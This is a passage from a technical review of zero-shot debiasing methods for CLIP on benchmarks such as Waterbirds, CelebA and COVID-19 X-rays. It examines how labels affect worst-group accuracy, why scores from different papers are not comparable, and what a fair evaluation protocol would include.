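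The results are less clear on the two medical benchmarks and FMoW. On ISIC, Yalavarthi and colleagues report a lead for DIAL over TIE that amounts to about three lesions. On FMoW, DIAL and TIE* are within half a point of TIE, but DAT is more than seven points ahead of all three. DAT also leads them on COVID-19, where the groups are tiny.

Labels matter most on Waterbirds. Among the methods that start from 31.93%, DIAL+ is the best without image labels, and it scores about 10 points below TIE and 14 below DAT. PRISM's reported 84.2% would match DAT, but Mertia and colleagues got only 67.91% when they reran PRISM on a similar backbone. With ResNet-50, however, Orth-Cali beats TIE using only an attribute list, and it scores slightly above DAT*, which uses class labels.

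### What the same labels achieve in training

TIE's labels record the background, not the bird, so they can't be used to train a bird classifier. But they do allow a simpler method than TIE. If the user knows the background, CLIP can compare only the group prompts that name it, as PerceptionCLIP does within each context. Lu and colleagues tested group prompts only without using the background labels, so it isn't clear that TIE makes the best use of them.

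DAT's labels include the class, so they can be used to train a classifier. But training on class labels alone can lower worst-group accuracy. According to *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, an ordinary linear classifier trained on ViT-L/14's embeddings averaged 94.7% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 28.3%, far below that of DIAL and, in most papers, that of plain prompts. The classifier learned a link between sex and hair colour from the training images that CLIP seems not to have learned from the web.

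Labels for the spurious attribute can improve accuracy on the worst group. GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.) gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group. You et al. applied these methods to CLIP, and with ViT-L/14 both reached about 90% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

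*Project-Probe-Aggregate* proposes a method, PPA, that guesses the groups instead. It leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and has three steps:

1. Project the class prompts' directions out of the image embeddings, then train a linear classifier on what remains. This is Orth-Proj in reverse. With much of the information about the bird gone, the classifier has to rely on the background.
2. Split each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, which probably have the unusual background. Train a second linear classifier on the full embeddings to predict these guessed groups.
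3. Add together the weight vectors of the groups in each class, which gives an ordinary classifier for the classes.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the first two steps flagged 80.4% of the worst group, or about 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Fewer than half of the flagged images belonged to that group.

The second classifier also has to allow for the groups' very different sizes. With $h_g$ for its score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ for that group's share of the training images, the loss on an image from group $g$ is

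$$\ell=-\log\frac{\beta_g^{\tau}\,e^{h_g}}{\sum_{g'}\beta_{g'}^{\tau}\,e^{h_{g'}}},$$

where $\tau$ is a setting close to 1. A small $\beta_g$ puts a rare group at a disadvantage during training, so the classifier learns to give it a higher $h_g$. PPA then drops $\beta_g$ when it classifies new images, and the rare group keeps its higher score. If the true groups were used with $\tau=1$, waterbirds on land would need about 4.1 more than landbirds on land to cancel the disadvantage, since the larger group has 62 times as many images.

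PPA reached worst-group accuracies of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA with ResNet-50. Replacing its guessed groups with the true ones raised these scores to only 86.8% and 91.5%. On MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the gain was half a percentage point. PPA still needs labels for the spurious attribute on validation images, because it keeps the version of the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy on those images.

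Jiang and colleagues found something similar with debiased prompt tuning (DPT), which learns a few vectors to place before the class name in each prompt. DPT uses CLIP's predictions of the spurious attribute to give more weight to small and difficult groups. With ViT-L/14 and the same form of prompt tuning, DPT came within a point of GroupDRO trained with true labels. The two methods also weight the groups differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

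True spurious labels add 10 to 19 points to TIE's accuracy on Waterbirds but only two or three to a trained classifier's. The likely reason is that training spreads the effect of each label over thousands of images, and the finished classifier doesn't need a background label for a new image. TIE* applies its guessed label directly to the image it is classifying, so a single wrong guess is enough to cause an error.

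The next table compares the trained classifiers with DAT, using ViT-L/14. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | Labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | class | 65.9% / 97.6% | 28.3% / 94.7% |
| DPT | class | 86.5% / 90.2% | 88.4% / 89.7% |
| PPA | class; both for validation images | 87.2% / 94.6% | 90.4% / 91.0% |
| DFR | class and spurious | 89.7% / 97.8% | 85.6% / 90.8% |
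| GroupDRO | class and spurious | 90.8% / 96.4% | 88.3% / 91.2% |
| DAT | class and spurious | 83.3% / 89.6% | 84.9% / 86.5% |

DAT has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods that use spurious labels. On Waterbirds, it used both labels for the whole training split to choose its 224 reference images, so GroupDRO's lead of more than seven points there doesn't come from having more labels. But with ResNet-50, GroupDRO and DAT both scored 75.1% on Waterbirds, nine points behind PPA. A user with thousands of labelled images should probably train a classifier.

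### A classifier built on the reference images

The case for DAT is stronger when the user has only a few hundred labelled images. Testing it requires comparing DAT with a simple classifier built from the same images, such as a nearest-neighbour or linear classifier. With 224 reference images and 768 coordinates per embedding, many boundaries would separate the two classes perfectly, so the linear classifier would need strong regularization.

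A simple linear rule might do well because the reference set has equal numbers from each group. In the toy example, averaging the waterbirds in a balanced set gives (0.6, 0) and averaging the landbirds gives (−0.6, 0). The backgrounds cancel, so using these averages in place of the prompts classifies all four kinds of image correctly. If 95% of each type of bird were on its usual background, the averages would be (0.6, 0.72) and (−0.6, −0.72), and the waterbird on land would score −0.22 for "waterbird" and be misclassified. Much of the benefit of DAT's spurious labels may therefore come from balancing the reference set, which would help almost any classifier.

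Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't report either baseline. They tried replacing their density measure with a plain nearest-neighbour distance, but that distance only rescales the similarity between image and text, so the test doesn't show how well the reference images would work without the prompts. The papers on TIE and DIAL don't compare their methods with any classifier trained on class labels. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* compares trained classifiers with Orth-Cali, but those classifiers were trained on the full training set.

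The missing test, training a linear classifier on the same 224 images, would take little extra compute because DAT already produces all the embeddings it needs. If the classifier scored above 83.33% with ViT-L/14, a user who had those images would have little reason to choose DAT. A clearly lower score would be good evidence that DAT's combination of text and density uses a small labelled set more effectively than a linear classifier does.

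## Whether scores from different papers can be compared

Published scores for the same method, benchmark and backbone can differ by more than 20 percentage points. Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61.60% for TIE* with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, but *SAGE* reports 39.1% from its own run. The SAGE method reached 47.8%, which is about nine points above the second TIE* score and 14 below the first.

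### Different starting scores

The table shows that papers report different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds even for plain prompts. The last row comes from the supplementary material of *Target Bias Is All You Need*, which compares ZSDebias with several other methods.

| Paper | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 41.37% | 31.93% | 35.36% |
| *SAGE* | 27.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
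| RoboShot paper | 27.9% | 27.3% | not tested |
| Chuang and colleagues | not tested | 45.3% | 39.6% |
| Molahasani and colleagues | not tested | 36.4% | 38.3% |
| *Target Bias Is All You Need*, supplement | not tested | 45.45% | 32.08% |

CLIP makes the same predictions if the weights, prompts, preprocessing and test images are the same, so at least one of these must differ between the papers. The supplement used 1,199 Waterbirds images, the size of the validation split, whereas the standard test set has 5,794.

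For ViT-B/32, the 14-point difference between the scores reported by Lu and colleagues and by *SAGE* probably comes from RoboShot's set-up. *SAGE* reports aligning this model with that set-up, and its score is within half a point of RoboShot's. Yalavarthi and colleagues report the same starting scores as Lu and colleagues. They used OpenAI's weights for ViT-B/32 and say that their choice of backbones follows both earlier papers. If all these papers used those weights, the difference must come from the prompts or the preprocessing.

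Prompts alone could explain the difference. In *SAGE*'s own tests with ViT-B/32, averaging all 80 templates gave 23.5% and picking one at random gave 34.2%. But *SAGE* doesn't name its weights or give the exact wording behind its plain-prompt scores, so this is unproven. Running both sets of prompts with both sets of weights would show whether it is right.

Differences in weights may matter more for ViT-L/14, which is the name of an architecture, not a particular trained model. Yalavarthi and colleagues used a version trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The papers with starting scores near 45% may have used OpenAI's original version.

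The averages aren't comparable either. *SAGE* reports one average of 92.7% with a worst-group accuracy of 23.5%. With that worst-group accuracy, an unweighted average over the images in the standard test set couldn't exceed 91.5%, even if CLIP classified every image in the other groups correctly. Ye and colleagues probably weight the groups by their shares of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues recommend. Lu and colleagues' averages look more like unweighted ones. The difference between 68.48% and 80.4% for plain prompts with ViT-B/32 may therefore come partly from how the averages were calculated.

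Subtracting the starting score doesn't make scores from different papers comparable. With ViT-L/14, TIE* gained 30 points in Lu and colleagues' tests and 11.5 in *SAGE*'s. With ViT-B/32, it gained less in Lu and colleagues' tests (20 points) than in *SAGE*'s (28 points).

### The wording of the prompts

Even within one paper, the ranking of methods can depend on the few words used to name the background. Lu and colleagues tried three wordings with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, and the table shows the worst-group accuracy for each.

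| Method | Default wording | Bare names | "A photo with a spurious feature, …" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Words | 60.28% | 61.99% | 60.44% | 60.9% |
| Orth-Cali | 54.99% | 64.08% | 67.14% | 62.1% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.78% | 23.37% | 46.20% | 43.1% |
| RoboShot | 54.41% | 44.35% | 45.99% | 48.3% |
| TIE* | 61.24% | 56.14% | 67.60% | 61.7% |

Orth-Cali ranks fourth with the default wording, first with the bare names and second with the longer phrase. On average, Orth-Cali, TIE* and Ideal Words score within about a point of each other. Ideal Words varies by far the least with the wording, which matters to a user who has no labelled images to help choose one.

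It isn't clear whether Lu and colleagues gave every method the same default prompt wording. They state in their main text that they used the original developers' spurious prompts where these existed, but in their appendix that they gave their own label and spurious prompts to every method except plain zero-shot classification. These statements contradict each other for Waterbirds and CelebA.

A different set-up can even reverse an effect. With ViT-L/14, group prompts cut worst-group accuracy by about two thirds in Lu and colleagues' tests, but raised it from 45.45% to 57.78% in the supplement to *Target Bias Is All You Need*. Reading only one of these papers would give the wrong idea of how reliable group prompts are.

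### Copied scores and reused code

Researchers often copy a competitor's scores from an earlier paper, which saves work but also spreads mistakes. In their CelebA table, Yalavarthi and colleagues give TIE* the scores of TIE. With ViT-L/14, the table lists 84.60% for TIE*, but Lu and colleagues reported 81.98%. Correcting this raises the lead of Yalavarthi and colleagues' own method, DIAL, over TIE* from 0.6 to 3.3 points. With ViT-B/32, the mistake makes little difference because TIE and TIE* have almost equal scores.

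The Waterbirds table by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues appears to contain a larger error. It seems to list RoboShot with ResNet-50 at a worst-group accuracy of 69.60%, an average of 96.05% and a gap of 42.45 points, but those accuracies are only 26.45 points apart. Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 26.61% and an average of 69.06%, which do differ by 42.45 points, so the average was probably entered in the worst-group column with two digits swapped. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe DAT's largest lead as about 14 points, which is its lead over Orth-Cali on this backbone, so they evidently didn't treat 69.60% as a real score.

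The same subtraction shows that the table's Orth-Cali score of 60.84% is wrong, because the printed gap matches Lu and colleagues' 64.80%. Checking the gaps in a spreadsheet would have caught both errors.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give one column of scores the wrong heading. It is labelled "A photo with a spurious feature", but the scores are for the default wording. The column gives TIE* 61.24% and DAT* 64.02%. Lu and colleagues measured 67.60% for TIE* with the "spurious feature" wording, so the claim that DAT* does best under both wordings lacks support.

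Rerunning a competitor's code doesn't guarantee comparable scores. An and colleagues tested PerceptionCLIP on the Waterbirds training images, and Lu and colleagues seem to have done the same without saying so. All six worst-group scores that Lu and colleagues report for PerceptionCLIP on Waterbirds match a whole number of images in a training group. For example, 48.21% is 27 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and 46.20% is 85 of the 184 landbirds on water. At least three of the six can't come from the test groups, which have 642 or 2,255 images each.

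If this is right, PerceptionCLIP was tested on different images from every other method in the table, and the comparison of prompt-editing methods is less reliable than it looks. The later papers on DAT and DIAL repeat these scores. The CelebA scores may have the same problem, including the 80.22% with ResNet-50, one of only two results that beat TIE.

On Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues' worst-group scores for RoboShot with ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ALIGN match the RoboShot paper's to the last published digit, but their plain-prompt scores don't. The RoboShot and plain-prompt rows in their table therefore seem to come from different set-ups. With ViT-B/32, RoboShot's gain over plain prompts is 13 points in their table and 26.5 points in the RoboShot paper.

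### How precise a worst-group score is

Lu and colleagues describe their results as deterministic because none of the methods involves training. Repeated runs on the same images do give the same score, but the test images are only a sample of those that a user might want to classify, and another sample would give a different score.

The COVID-19 benchmark is the extreme case. The papers on TIE, DAT and DIAL don't state its group sizes, but the scores allow a good guess. Many of the averages fit a test set of 144 X-rays. For example, 61.81% is 89 of 144, 62.50% is 90 and 75.69% is 109. The worst-group scores fit groups of 23, 29, 34 and 58, which add up to 144.

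DIAL's gain over plain prompts is therefore one X-ray if the worst group has 29 images, or two if it has 58. Over the whole test set, DIAL classified one fewer X-ray correctly than plain prompts did.

The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for several scores, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual formula for small groups. The group sizes for COVID-19 and CelebA are inferred from the scores.

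| Benchmark | Method and model | Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | plain prompts, BiomedCLIP | 13 of 29 | 44.83% | 28–62% |
| COVID-19 | DIAL, BiomedCLIP | 14 of 29 | 48.28% | 31–66% |
| CelebA | DAT, ViT-B/32 | 139 of 177 | 78.53% | 72–84% |
| Waterbirds | TIE, ViT-L/14 | 506 of 642 | 78.82% | 75–82% |
| Waterbirds | plain prompts, ViT-B/32 | 933 of 2,255 | 41.37% | 39–43% |

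If the COVID-19 group has 58 images, the interval for plain prompts narrows to 33–58%, and DIAL's score is still well within it. The intervals also assume that the images are independent, but several X-rays of one patient would provide less information than the same number from different patients.

The standard CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group would have a confidence interval of 79–89%. But blond men aren't always the worst group. No whole number of correct predictions out of 180 or 177 gives DIAL's 85.24% with ViT-L/14, so its worst group was probably one of the larger ones, which have at least 2,480 images. The interval for such a group is at most about 1.4 points either way, so a single margin of error for the whole benchmark would be misleading.

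Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. Because the methods classify the same images, they should be compared on the images where they disagree. If a method corrects some of CLIP's errors in a group and introduces no new ones, it must correct at least six images to reach the usual 5% level in an exact sign test. Correcting five gives a p-value of 6.25%. DIAL's net gain of one or two X-rays can't pass this test. DAT*'s gain might, if its 72.41% comes from the same group, but checking would require the predictions for each image.

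Reported worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate the true value, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups of 29 images, chance will usually push at least one group below 80%, and the expected worst-group score is only about 72%. The underestimate is largest when a method has made accuracy equal across groups, which is the goal of these methods.

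### How researchers chose the settings

Labels can also affect a score when they are used to choose settings. Some papers state that labels were used this way, while others don't explain how their settings were chosen.

| Method | Setting | How the developers chose it | Did labels influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP | temperature $\tau$ | best of four values for each dataset | yes |
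| Orth-Cali | $\lambda=1000$ | after seeing worst-group accuracy rise with $\lambda$ | yes |
| SAGE | $K=1$ template | after comparing five values on Waterbirds and CelebA | yes |
| DAT | $\lambda$, number of neighbours, size of reference sets | not explained | unknown |
| DIAL | $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and two others | label-free search, with unpublished ranges | unknown |

A "yes" isn't necessarily a serious problem. SAGE's results on PACS and VLCS are a reasonable test, because its developers chose $K$ on other data. PerceptionCLIP's temperature is more of a problem, because An and colleagues chose it on the same images they used for the reported score.

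For DAT, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give no rule for changing $\lambda$ between benchmarks. They plot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds against $\lambda$, the number of neighbours and the size of the reference sets. They needed labels to calculate that accuracy, but the paper doesn't show that they used the plot to choose the settings. The plotted scores, which are for ViT-L/14, are fairly stable, but a simpler version of DAT with ViT-B/32 was more sensitive. Its worst-group accuracy with the plain distance to a reference image was 71.49% using the 10th-nearest image and 61.06% using the 40th-nearest.

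DIAL's label-free search is an advantage over the other methods. But the chosen $\alpha$ varies between 0.1 and 0.75 across the benchmarks, and Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report the ranges they searched. They also don't report the softmax temperature and the cut-off that DIAL uses to discard features, or how many features DIAL+ treats as spurious. They write that readers can recover the settings by running the search, but readers can't repeat the search without knowing its ranges. It would be unfair to treat these omissions as evidence that they tuned on the test labels.

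Similarly, the supplement to *Target Bias Is All You Need* doesn't say whether two competing methods were tuned on the same images used to score them. For one method, the paper keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. For the other, it uses a validation set to choose how many features to remove. The reported scores are on CelebA's validation images and 1,199 Waterbirds images.

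This kind of selection inflates scores more when groups are small. If ten settings each had a true accuracy of 50% on a group of 29 images, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 64% on average. Real settings share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could easily exceed DIAL's gain on COVID-19.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Most of these problems would take little compute to fix, because most of the methods need no training and work on embeddings that a researcher can compute once.

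1. **Share the embeddings.** One team publishes the image embeddings for each backbone, with the exact weights, the preprocessing and the group of every test image. For Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the test embeddings take up about 18 megabytes. Every method then starts from the same plain-prompt score. SegDebias changes the pixels, so it would also need the images and the model.
2. **Fix several wordings before testing.** Every method receives the same class prompts and the same ten or so descriptions of the spurious attribute. Researchers report the mean and the lowest score across the wordings, since a user can't know which wording is best.
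3. **List every input.** The list includes labelled images used to choose settings, the images used to calculate averages or scales, and any other pretrained network. A method that receives class labels also has to face a linear classifier trained on the same labelled images.
4. **Choose the settings on other data.** Developers could tune on Waterbirds and CelebA, publish the values or the full search procedure, and then run the method unchanged on ISIC, FMoW and new benchmarks. If a method needs tuning for each task, the labelled images used for tuning count as an input.
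5. **Run the competitors again.** Copied scores appear in a separate column with their source. Everyone uses the same test split and the same definition of average accuracy, and a script checks that each gap equals the difference between the two accuracies.
6. **Report counts for every group.** Each result gives the number of correct answers, the number of images and a confidence interval for each group, not just the worst one. Publishing the individual predictions lets others compare two methods image by image. For an interval of five points either way at 50% accuracy, a group needs about 385 images, so the COVID-19 benchmark would have to grow about tenfold.
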